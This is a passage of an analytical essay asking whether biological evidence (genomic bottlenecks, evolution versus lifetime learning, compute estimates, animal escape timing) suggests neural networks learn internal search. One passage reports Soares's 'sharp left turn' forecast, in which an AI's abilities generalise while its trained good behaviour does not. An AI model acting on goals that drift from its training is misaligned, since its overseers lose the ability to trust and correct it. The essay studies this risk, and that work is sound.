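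In HalfCheetah, uncompressed networks often earned their reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs. The compressed networks ran conventionally and adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by half. Compression therefore seems to have discouraged solutions that worked only in the original conditions, although the evidence comes from a single simulated body.

Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their model isn't realistic evolution. Gradient descent drives both loops, and the connections that one p-network learns feed directly into the next generation's genome, whereas animals don't write what they have learned into their genes.

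### Training the wiring rules directly

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, removed that shortcut. In their model, a table $X$ lists how strongly each neuron expresses each of a few genes, and a small table $O$ gives the attraction between every pair of genes. Multiplying them gives the connections:

$$W = X O X^{T}$$

If one neuron expresses only gene A, another expresses only gene B, and the attraction between A and B is 0.5, the connection between the neurons has strength 0.5. On each training step the model builds $W$, measures the error on the task, updates $X$ and $O$ to reduce it, and discards $W$, so the connection strengths are never trained directly.

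In the most compressed version, neurons sit on a grid and each gene's expression spreads out from a centre, so a few numbers per gene determine what every neuron expresses. This version reached over 80% accuracy on MNIST with roughly 155 parameters, about one 4,000th of the full network's. However, a non-biological method that builds the connections from a fixed random table and a small trained one did about as well on the same multi-layer network. Much of the compression therefore comes from the task being easy to compress, rather than from anything special about genetic rules.

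Barabási and colleagues also tested the case where evolution prepares an animal to learn. The network is given one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, adjusts its connections twice, and then has to classify new examples. An outer loop changes the wiring rules so that these two adjustments work as well as possible. Accuracy was 89.5% without compression, 90.5% with 10-fold compression, 89.3% with 25-fold and 83.2% with 1,000-fold. Moderate compression can therefore produce a network that learns about as well as an uncompressed one. With further training, the uncompressed network overfitted its training characters and got worse, while the compressed networks didn't.

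*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a similar model in which the small network gives a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed strength, which is closer to the randomness of real development. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites a related 2022 model by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another and got networks that could control movement.

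*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to memory. The network reads a stream of zeros and ones, and one of its tasks is to report whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd number of ones, for every $n$ up to a limit that rises during training. Whenever the network masters one length, the method adds a copy of the same group of neurons to handle the next. A small g-network generates the links between the copies. It stays nearly the same size as lengths are added, whereas training the links directly takes more parameters for each one. Compression also led the network to reuse similar wiring at every step. The generated links had correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 from copy to copy, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. Small groups of neurons also withstood random disturbances better when their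 links came from the g-network.

Bottlenecks don't always work this well. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, limited the number of rules by which connections change with experience, expecting better adaptation to new conditions. Performance was poor because it was hard to optimise the rules and their assignment to connections at the same time. They note that other researchers succeeded by clustering similar rules.

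### From a short genome to search

The argument about search builds on the same arithmetic. The genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain, so the brain has to inherit something shorter. A general method for working out responses takes fewer bits than a stored response for every situation, as in the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues. Natural selection would then have favoured general methods, such as searching through possible actions.

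*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses this reasoning to discount humans as evidence that neural networks will learn to search. Vendrov points out that current models are massively over-parametrised, meaning that they have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, so they are not short of bits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, that makes 2.8 trillion bits, over 400 times the capacity of the human genome. If a shortage of bits led humans to search, a network without that shortage may never learn to.

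The reader who thought this overestimated the bottleneck argued that a bundle of heuristics can't build a printing press or a steam engine unless long evolutionary trial and error has put the right heuristics there. People built steam engines without generations of breeding for the skill. The objection also implies, though the reader didn't say so, that a genome of unlimited size would still contain nothing about steam engines, because no ancestor had ever faced the problem. People have to work such problems out at run time because the problems are new, however large the genome is. Neural networks face new problems too, so this part of the human case does carry over to them.

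The steam engine isn't a clean example of search, though. Engineers improved it over many decades by building versions and passing on what worked. Pope observes that in most other species, the genome is the only channel from one generation to the next. Humans also pass on information through culture, which has no comparable limit on bits. Vendrov also doubts that people search much. He thinks someone solving a hard problem may evaluate a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies, which he calls "not very search-like".

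### Do the compressed networks search?

The bottleneck experiments found reusable wiring, good performance before training and, in some cases, better learning, but none shows that compression produces search. A network that recognises digits has no actions to compare. The BeamRider network scores nine possible moves in a single pass and takes the best, but it doesn't work out what would follow from each move, so it searches only in a very weak sense.

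The BeamRider result weakens the argument from the genome, which depends on heuristics needing long descriptions. A good player can be described with fewer than 1,000 parameters, a compression of about 3,500 times. Deer mouse burrows and spider webs suggest that real genomes can also hold short descriptions of useful heuristics. If wiring rules can encode skilled reflexes this compactly, a shortage of bits gives less reason to replace them with search.

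But these experiments weren't a fair test of search. The g-network copies a p-network that gradient descent has already trained, so it would be unlikely to contain a search algorithm unless the p-network did. Barabási and colleagues trained the wiring rules directly, but on character recognition, a task where planning doesn't help. A better test would use a task where planning helps, such as solving mazes the network has never seen, and vary the size of the g-network to see whether smaller ones search more.

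The genome's few bits could also encode a rule for learning instead of a procedure for search. The genome limits what an animal has at birth, but the adult brain can hold much more. The habitual driver learned to turn at the church and the bridge, so the genome never had to encode those turns. A short learning rule can fill a brain with stored responses over a lifetime, and the adult may then behave like a lookup table that took very few bits to inherit. In a small example from *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), agents inherit rules for changing their connections and then make eight attempts at a maze, each of up to 200 steps. After a poor attempt they tend to explore new directions, and after finding a shortcut they use it again. They discover good routes by walking them, and this behaviour doesn't require them to compare routes beforehand.

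The outer loop isn't guaranteed to produce a learner either. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) trained networks across many related tasks and found that it sometimes produced a network that applies one fixed heuristic to all of them. The outcome depended on the range of tasks and on how long the agent had to use what it learned. An agent with a short life has little time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Zador likewise notes that insects and other short-lived animals behave mostly by instinct.

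Comparing species gives only weak evidence that a small genome acts as a description-length pressure. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals under a tighter bottleneck should depend more on learning after birth. Humans fit this, since we have a very long childhood and our wiring list exceeds our genome by far more than a mouse's exceeds its own. But animals with a larger mismatch also have larger brains, which would help with learning and planning even without a bottleneck. The roundworm relies on reflexes and simple learning, though its genome is only a thirtieth the length of ours. This is consistent with the argument, because that genome is more than big enough to specify 302 neurons. But it shows that a small genome alone produces no pressure towards general methods, since the pressure also depends on how much the genome has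 to specify.

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, offers the best support for a link between the genome's small size and search. Its place cells, neurons that each become active in a particular location, form a map when a rat pup first explores outside its nest. The tendency to form the map is innate, but the pup learns the map's contents. A genome needs few bits to specify a system that builds maps, and an animal could use its map to compare routes. The genome's small size may well therefore have favoured the machinery that planning uses. But a map also helps an animal that only learns which place has food, so the genome's small size is a much better explanation for why humans learn than for why they plan.

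### The nearest pressures in machine learning

Developers use several methods that push networks towards simpler solutions, but none limits the number of bits the way a genome does.

During training, weight decay penalises a network in proportion to the sum of its squared parameters. It therefore favours small values, which Vendrov distinguished from short descriptions. Suppose two inputs to a unit always carry the same signal. The unit can read one of them with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 1, or both with a strength of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weight decay favours using both connections, although a list of connections would be shorter with one. It also penalises every copy of a repeated circuit, whereas a genome can specify the circuit once and build it a thousand times. Search often repeats the same evaluation for each candidate, so a genome would favour search more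 strongly than weight decay does.

Sharing parameters comes closer to that kind of reuse. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of parameters at every position in an image. Barabási and colleagues count 61,706 parameters in LeNet-5, an early network of this type, and more than 420,000 if each position has its own. The network performs the same number of multiplications either way, just as a brain uses the same energy to run a circuit however compactly the genome specifies it. But engineers choose where to share parameters, and training can then use all the remaining ones freely.

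Training's bias towards simple functions is an even weaker limit on bits, and it can't distinguish a table from a search that gives the same answers. A reader of Vendrov's essay defended a version of Wentworth's argument that training is more likely to land on solutions with short descriptions. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was. The reader replied that "short" was relative and could mean 500 gigabytes, which is nearly 700 times the capacity of the human genome. Vendrov also gave the counterexample of a model that is just a square grid of random numbers. In general, the shortest way to describe what it does is to list the numbers. Simpler grids exist, but random initialization almost never produces one.

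Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. The student has fewer parameters, which sets a hard limit on its description length. But a smaller dense network also performs fewer FLOPs, so distillation limits description length and computation together. The genome limits description length without limiting computation in the same way, because a g-network of 2,000 parameters still generates a p-network that runs at full size. Distillation can also remove search. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, evaluates tens of thousands of positions before each move, and its policy network is trained to predict the move that this search selects. Vendrov expects that the policy network on its own doesn't search, though he is unsure, and a reader was confident that it does in a broader sense.

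Vendrov thinks a real bottleneck could appear if developers spread training over many machines with slow connections, so that each machine could send only a little information about how to change the parameters. But the limit would apply to each message, so after thousands of messages the finished network could still hold as much information as its parameters allow. To impose a limit like the genome's, a developer would have to limit the total information that training can put into the network, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with the g-network.

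## Which level of biological optimisation does training a model correspond to?

Natural selection and learning both shape an animal's brain. A language model also goes through two stages, training and use, but they don't correspond to the two biological processes in an obvious way. Researchers have compared gradient descent to evolution, to learning within a lifetime, and to a mixture of the two. The choice of comparison determines which of an animal's costs count as costs of training and which count as costs of use.

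### Evolution as training

Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection to gradient descent, and the brain to the network that gradient descent produces. Under this comparison, everything that happens after birth, including learning, corresponds to using the trained network. The closest thing to that learning in a language model is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from the text it is given while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a model that reads a few invented words and their meanings can use them in its next sentence, but not once the text is gone.

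They argue that simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a base optimizer doesn't need to produce a system that searches for solutions. Human survival on the savanna, however, seems to have benefited from such search. Animals with nervous systems, unlike plants, can do part of the optimisation themselves, using information about their surroundings. People can do this even in surroundings that none of their ancestors faced, which is how they came to build computers.

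Some artificial networks already seem to work this way. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by two other groups, who trained networks on many varied tasks. The trained networks could adapt to new tasks without retraining, apparently by running a learning procedure of their own. Hubinger and colleagues also expect such procedures to be more likely in networks with memory, because storing intermediate results gives a network longer to finish a computation. A language model that writes out its reasoning has this kind of memory.

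Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, uses the same comparison to make a prediction about goals. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) notes that people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, so their abilities extended far beyond the conditions that shaped them. Their goals did not come to match the "objective" of natural selection. Apes eat because they are hungry, and when their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they kept enjoying food and invented condoms. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different training situations, but that nothing comparable leads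 it towards one particular goal.

Pope thinks human abilities took off because people began to pass on part of what they learned instead of losing it all at death, and that this explanation doesn't apply to AI training. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates before natural selection makes its next small change. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then slightly adjust the starting point, so they have no similar loss to reduce.

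Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks Pope explains only part of what happened. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he says that progress also requires people to pick out good ideas and keep building on them. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes thought that the AI models available in January 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree. They could judge whether an idea made sense, but they lost what they had worked out when the text they were reading ended, unless further training added it to their parameters.

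Pope's objection weakens Soares's forecast of a sudden jump more than it weakens the claim about search. Natural selection, however inefficient, did produce animals that plan, and Hubinger and colleagues need only that as an existence proof. But a newborn's brain became a planner's through an inner process with billions of updates of its own, so the example doesn't show that selection alone can produce a finished planner.

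*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes comparing training to animal breeding instead of natural selection. A breeder has a particular trait in mind and can change the criteria if the animals develop a fault. This matches the developer's role better, but a breeder still chooses among whole animals and can only affect their brains through their genes, whereas gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter.

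### Lifetime learning as training

Byrnes proposed a different match in an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The essay compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the code they write for building and training a network, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained network in use.

He gives a practical reason for leaving the outer process to people. He argues that automated search over algorithms works best when the algorithm is very complicated but takes little computation to run, so a computer can test it millions of times. An image classifier is like this because it has to capture countless details about the shapes and colours of things. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles but may have to run for weeks before anyone can tell how good it is. If each trial takes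 months, engineers will inspect the result and fix the problem themselves instead of waiting for an automated process to make one small change at a time.

Byrnes also describes an inefficiency that directly affects search. A network's architecture fixes its operations, so a network that sorts a list has to use matrix multiplications, even though the chip has much faster ways of comparing numbers. Byrnes expects algorithms learned under this constraint to run far more slowly than the same algorithms written by a programmer, possibly by orders of magnitude.

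Natural selection didn't face quite the same restriction, because it could change the neurons and how they connect. AlphaZero's engineers also avoided it by writing the tree search themselves and training a network only to judge positions and suggest moves. A language model that learned to search within its layers would have to build the whole procedure out of the operations its architecture provides. Each candidate might therefore take more computation than it does in a brain or in a program like AlphaZero, which would raise $c$, the cost of a bit of run-time optimisation in the extended model of search. The extra computation may be modest if most of the work is judging candidates, which networks do well, and larger if the hard part is keeping track of them.

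The line between training and use is also less sharp in people than in most AI systems. When someone works on a hard problem for ten minutes, their brain changes as they work, and in the last five minutes they rely on what they learned in the first five. Byrnes thinks that people use a single process to learn things and to work things out. A language model has two processes. Gradient descent changes its parameters in training, and a different process, within those fixed parameters, has to make sense of new information in use. He doubted that developers would get both to work well, partly because a model that already knows a lot has less reason to learn how to learn.

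Developers have since gone further in this direction than Byrnes expected. They train language models to reason at length on problems with known answers, and the models apply some of this ability to new problems while their parameters stay fixed. In his 2025 review, Byrnes cites an example in which OpenAI's o1 model revised its first assumption about which part of a program produced an error message as it reasoned. The comparison with evolution fits such a model better than it fits GPT-3, which Byrnes had in mind when he wrote the earlier essay.

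One reader of Pope's essay asked him whether very long chains of reasoning recreate the conditions of human evolution, with a long inner process that the outer one can't supervise. Another reader replied that training can use the content of the reasoning to adjust the model, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each chain with everything it learned before. Both differences are real, but the first is smaller when developers reward only the final answer.

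### Training as both

Zador argues that training an artificial network corresponds to neither evolution nor learning alone. Animals are born with many abilities that natural selection has built into their wiring. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt as soon as it is born. An artificial network usually starts from random connections, so its training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for training as "supervised learning".

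The amount of data makes the comparison with evolution plausible. Developers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about images. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to get as many answers. Children learn to recognise things with far less help, and Zador thinks they can because evolution has already extracted regularities from the lives of an immense number of ancestors.

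Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, makes a similar comparison for language in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. He imagines a line of parents and children going back 100,000 years, each hearing about 20,000 words a day:

$$100{,}000 \times 365 \times 20{,}000 = 730 \text{ billion words}$$

GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, and newer models train on trillions. Researchers who train models on about as much language as a child encounters use only about 100 million words. In quantity, a language model's training data is closer to the experience of a whole lineage than to that of one person.

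However, the child never receives those 730 billion words. They affected the genome only by influencing who had children, so almost all of their content is lost. GPT-3 could store details from any of its 300 billion training tokens. So today's models train on an evolutionary amount of data, but they take in much more of it than a genome can.

Grimmer likens one training run to one lifetime. He complains that researchers usually leave out evolution and so assume "by engineering fiat" that the mind starts nearly blank. He proposes adding an outer loop that simulates evolution by adjusting the starting parameters and the learning rule across many training runs. Researchers could then see whether simulated evolution favours innate knowledge or general-purpose learning.

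### What human planning is evidence of

The three comparisons differ in what the process adjusts, what feedback it gets and how much it can pass on.

| | Evolution as training | Lifetime learning as training | Training as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | The genome, and through it the brain at birth | The connections of one brain | Starting wiring and later learning, in one set of parameters |
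| Feedback | Number of offspring | Rewards, surprises and mistakes during life | A correction for every parameter at every step |
| Information passed on | At most 750 megabytes per genome | Whatever the adult brain holds, until death | All the parameters, in exact copies |
| Counterpart of use | A whole life, including learning | An adult's thinking and acting | An adult's thinking and acting |
| Who pays for computation in use | The animal, with effects on its offspring | The animal, with an effect on learning only if effort is unpleasant | Provider and customers, with an effect on training only if developers add a penalty |

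Natural selection has by far the weakest feedback. In the earlier model, one bit of optimisation halves the remaining options, so a generation in which half the animals reproduce applies about one bit. Sexual reproduction can raise this by letting selection act on many genes separately, but the figure is still tiny compared with a billion updates per lifetime.

If evolution corresponds to training, a 30-year-old chess player is a trained system that has been running for 30 years, and much of what she does results from what happened in that time. When she compares three moves before choosing one, her planning is evidence about what such a system can do with a great deal of extra time. The right comparison would be a language model with a very long context, and we would learn little from it about a model that has to answer immediately.

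If training corresponds to lifetime learning, the same player is a trained model that has been running for a minute. Her planning shows that training can produce a system that searches, given an architecture and reward signals that natural selection had already tuned. Hunger and predators then correspond to pressures on the engineers who choose a network's size and depth, and only indirectly to a penalty in training.

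If training corresponds to both processes, her planning shows only that the two together can produce search. It can't show whether gradient descent, starting from random connections, would reach the same result.

Gradient descent seems closest to lifetime learning, because both adjust connections directly and get frequent feedback. But most of the biological evidence about energy and speed concerns natural selection, which compares whole animals. So the fact that people plan despite those pressures is more relevant to how developers choose between designs than to what a compute penalty does to a network during training.

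### Counting the compute

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, turned both biological processes into estimates of training compute in a 2020 report that tried to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. For a lifetime, she multiplied Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain by a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}$$

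For evolution, she tried to count the computation in every nervous system in our ancestors' history. Most of it took place in vast numbers of tiny animals comparable to the roundworm. With about $10^{21}$ of them alive at any time, each performing about $10^4$ FLOP/s for $10^{16}$ seconds, the total is:

$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Training runs have since passed the smaller of these figures. The rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs for GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. Newer frontier models may well have used more, but their developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

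| Process | Estimated FLOPs | Relative to one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.3 |
| One human lifetime to age 32 | $10^{24}$ | 1 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 500 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | $10^{41}$ | $10^{17}$ |

Carlsmith's range for the brain, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, would put a lifetime between $10^{22}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOPs. Grok 4's training used more than the top of that lifetime range, but about 200 trillion times less than the estimate for evolution.

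These totals don't show which comparison is right. If training corresponds to a lifetime, current methods use hundreds of times as much compute as a brain does, although they cover far more subjects than anyone could study. If it corresponds to evolution, they use a tiny fraction as much as evolution did. The evolutionary figure counts all the computation animals did while they lived, but natural selection acted only on how many offspring each animal left. The figure therefore estimates the compute needed to repeat evolution blindly, and gives little idea of what a more efficient process would need.

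The totals do affect one argument about search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that when developers use far more compute to train a model than to run it, it is generally better to do most of the optimisation in training and leave the model with heuristics. A person who thinks for ten minutes uses about $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, or roughly one part in 1.7 million of the lifetime total. A model of GPT-3's size that writes 5,500 tokens uses about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, or one part in 160 million of its training compute. By this measure, a person can devote a share about a hundred times as large to one decision, which would make search more attractive for people than for the model.

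However, if evolution is the training, ten minutes of thought uses less than $10^{-23}$ of the total compute. The suggestion would then predict that people rely almost entirely on heuristics. But people also plan, which makes more sense if the relevant comparison is between the compute used in thinking and the compute used over a lifetime, or if evolution's compute counts for little because so little information from it reached the genome.

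### What learning costs an animal

Developers use compute to train models, and animals use resources to learn too. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn better. They offered adult flies two fruit-flavoured surfaces for laying eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine, and later offered both without the quinine. They raised the next generation from the eggs then laid on the surface that hadn't been bitter, so flies that remembered which one to avoid contributed more offspring.

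The flies' learning improved over the generations, but Mery and Kawecki (2003) report in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that larvae from the improved lines competed less well for scarce food. The larvae had not yet learned anything about egg-laying surfaces, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than using it. In another experiment, flies from the improved lines laid fewer eggs when the experimenters made them use the ability repeatedly.

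Storing a memory can also make an animal less able to survive hardship. In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (2005), Mery and Kawecki found that flies induced to form long-term memories, which require the body to make new proteins, died sooner when deprived of water and food. A less durable kind of memory that needs no new proteins had no detectable effect on survival.

Flies even seem to avoid this burden when food is scarce. In *To favor survival under food shortage, the brain disables costly memory*, Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat (2013) showed that starved flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant experiences. When the experimenters artificially activated the neurons that normally enable this kind of memory, the starved flies formed these memories again but died sooner.

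What a fly gives up to have the ability to learn resembles what a developer spends on a larger or more complicated model, and what it gives up to form memories resembles training compute. But a developer can finish training a model before using it, while a fly has to learn, eat and avoid danger over the same few weeks with the same energy reserves.

A fly also can't pass its memories on. Suppose learning a response takes 1,000 units of energy and saves one unit each time the animal uses it instead of working it out. An animal that needs the response 200 times in its life loses 800 units by learning it. A developer who trains the same response into a model can copy it to every user, and a million uses would save a thousand times the energy spent on learning. Storing answers is therefore much more worthwhile in a widely used network than in an animal in the same situation. People may plan partly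 because each of them would have to spend the energy to learn the habit separately, which is a reason to expect less search in a widely used network than in a human.

### When learning pays

Not every animal gains from learning, even when learning takes little energy. Simulations by Shuvaev and colleagues favoured high innate ability, and Zador adds that animals born nearly competent can also reproduce earlier. Learning is worth the delay only if it brings adults to a higher level of ability.

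People often say that a changing environment favours learning. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2009) show in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that this depends on what changes. They separate how often the same action is best from how reliably an animal's experience indicates the best action. A simplified version of their argument takes $f$ as the chance that a fixed, inherited choice is right, $r$ as the chance that a choice based on experience is right, and $k$ as the cost of learning on the same scale. Learning is worthwhile when

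$$r - k > f$$

If the inherited choice is right 60% of the time, experience is right 80% of the time and the burden of learning is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points, learning does better, 70 to 60. If the environment changes so fast that experience is right only 65% of the time, learning does worse, 55 to 60. Dunlap and Stephens tested this in populations of fruit flies over 30 generations by varying how reliable the inherited choice and experience were. The flies evolved better learning under some patterns of change, while other patterns selected against it.

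Their result qualifies the model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which more diverse situations always favour more run-time optimisation. Diversity lowers $f$ because no fixed response suits every situation. But run-time optimisation also needs good enough information, because an animal or a network with poor information about its situation can search carefully and still choose badly.

### How learning can speed up evolution

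Although animals don't pass on what they learn, learning can change which genes spread. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. An animal that inherits part of a useful ability can learn the rest, which gives it an advantage over animals that inherit none of it. Selection then favours genes that supply more of the ability from the start.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan (1987) built a simple model of this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated animal has 20 connections, and only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible combinations of settings is useful. Without learning, selection can't make progress, because an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. A gene can fix a connection correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open. An animal tries random settings for its open connections, up to 1,000 times in its life, and has more offspring the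 sooner it finds the right combination.

At the start, each gene has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so only about three animals in a thousand have no wrong connection. Those animals have about 13 open connections on average, which leaves them roughly 8,000 combinations to guess from. Most of them fail, but the few that succeed have more offspring, and selection now has a slope to climb:

| Open connections (all others correct) | Expected fitness, from 1 to 20 |
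|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Recent work tests the effect in larger networks. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) let each network in a population learn a task by gradient descent and then scored it. Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues, they did not pass what a network learned into the next generation's genome. They built each new generation by making random changes to the parameters that the best networks had before learning.

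Evolution made the networks much faster at learning, but no better at a task before learning it. In one task, networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept it up for about five steps without learning, no better than untrained ones. In another task, networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

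The result fits Byrnes's comparison better than that of Hubinger and colleagues, since the outer process prepared networks to learn and the learning itself happened within each network's lifetime. The evidence is limited, though, because the networks inherited every parameter, leaving no genomic bottleneck, and each population faced a single task in every generation. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete and said it was unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones. Saving about 1,450 passes per network also took thousands of generations of training whole populations, which is the kind of heavy compute use that Pope says developers sensibly avoid.

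Grimmer offers a mathematical reason why selection would favour fast learners. If each mistake in childhood carries some risk of death, an animal's chance of growing up is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so early mistakes count as much as late ones. Suppose two animals start with a 90% chance of surviving each step and reach 99% once they have learned. Over ten steps, the one that takes five steps to learn has a 56% chance of surviving, and the one that takes a single step has an 82% chance. The usual training objective for a network doesn't penalise early mistakes, because a developer releases only the finished model and its early mistakes harm nobody.

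Hinton and Nowlan's model also shows when selection stops replacing flexible behaviour with fixed behaviour. Its animals search only in a loose sense, since they try settings out in the world instead of comparing options beforehand, and each try lowers their fitness by 0.019. An animal with five open connections needs about 32 tries and loses only 0.6 from a maximum fitness of 20, so selection to fix the last few connections is weak. If each try lowered fitness ten times as much, the same animal would lose about 6, and selection would favour the inherited solution much more strongly.

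## Do the time limits of predators, prey and foragers resemble limits on inference time?

Time can constrain an animal's decisions through a deadline or an opportunity cost. A fish choosing an escape direction has a deadline. It can keep deciding without penalty until a pike strikes, but if it is still deciding then, it will die. A bee that studies each flower for ten seconds is in no danger, but it collects less nectar in a day than a bee that takes two seconds. The lost nectar is an opportunity cost, which grows with every second. A deadline works like a fixed budget, while an opportunity cost is a marginal cost, added with each further step.

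### Escaping in a few milliseconds

The best-studied escape circuit is in fish, which have two giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. Each cell receives signals directly from the nerve of the inner ear and sends its axon across the midline and down the spinal cord. A single spike makes the trunk muscles on the opposite side contract almost simultaneously. The fish bends into a C, then straightens and shoots away. The Mauthner axon is very thick, so it conducts signals quickly but uses more energy than a thin axon would.

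Marquart, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*, startled zebrafish larvae with a vibration and filmed them at 1,000 frames per second. Some escapes began within 12 milliseconds and others after 16 to 50. The same larva could do either at the same vibration strength, but weaker vibrations more often led to slow escapes. The fast circuit has only three synapses between the sensory cells of the ear and the neurons that drive the muscles. The slow escapes depend on a separate cluster of about 20 neurons on each side of the brain, and they disappeared when the researchers destroyed these neurons with a laser.

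Zebrafish larvae are attracted to light, so the researchers also startled them in a dark arena with one lit spot. Only the slow escapes tended towards the spot. A few hundredths of a second were therefore enough for the larvae to use their eyes. Nothing suggests that they compared several directions, so the slow escape looks like a better-informed heuristic rather than a search.

*The archerfish predictive C-start* (Schuster, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment that tested whether a delay of a few milliseconds could affect a fish's survival, which some researchers used to argue was impossible. Zebrafish larvae that had one Mauthner cell and its axon removed lost all their fast, powerful escapes to one side, and the ability hadn't returned when they were adults. Larvae with both cells intact were more likely to survive attacks by a natural predator. But the operation reduced the power of the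 escape as well as its speed, so the result doesn't show how much the delay alone affected survival.

Even with such circuits, animals often stay where they are after noticing a predator, according to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. Fleeing uses energy, and *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice* adds that an animal in hiding can't feed or look for a mate. A threatened animal may therefore face both a deadline and an opportunity cost. Zebrafish seem to use a simple rule, fleeing when the approaching predator takes up a large enough angle in their field of view. The rule needs one measurement and no comparison of options, but McKee and McHenry (2020), in *The Strategy of Predator Evasion in Response to a Visual Looming Stimulus*, calculated that it helps only when the predator approaches at less than about twice the fish's escape speed.

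### How far an animal can see

A threat closing at 10 metres per second gives an animal 0.1 seconds to react if the animal notices it from 1 metre away, and 10 seconds from 100 metres. Water absorbs and scatters light, so a fish usually notices a threat only when it is already close.

The neuroscientist Malcolm MacIver and the palaeontologist Lars Schmitz think this mattered for the evolution of planning. With colleagues, they showed in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017) that the eyes of our fish ancestors tripled in size and moved to the top of the head long before fins became limbs. They measured 59 fossils. According to Northwestern University's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017), the average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres over 12 million years. Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?*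 (2017) reports how far the team's model says such eyes could see, and dividing by 10 metres per second gives the longest possible warning:

| | Visual range | Warning at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Small eyes in water | just over 6 m | about 0.6 s |
| Large eyes in water | nearly 7 m | about 0.7 s |
| Small eyes in air | 200 m | 20 s |
| Large eyes in air | 600 m | 60 s |

Larger eyes would have given a fish less than a tenth of a second of extra time when looking through water, but 40 seconds when looking through air. MacIver and Schmitz infer that these animals hunted like crocodiles, with their eyes just above the surface, and that seeing prey on land favoured the evolution of limbs. MacIver adds that the ability to see further later favoured animals that could weigh several possible futures.

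He told Quanta Magazine that animals in water have only a few milliseconds to react. In his own model they have longer, since even a fast predator needs over half a second to cover 6 metres. A few milliseconds is realistic for an ambush at close range, which can also happen on land. The fossils also preserve eye sockets, which can't show whether the animals planned. Barbara Finlay, an evolutionary neuroscientist, doubts that planning arose only with vision, and gives the example of salmon, which migrate upstream by smell.

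### A simulated chase

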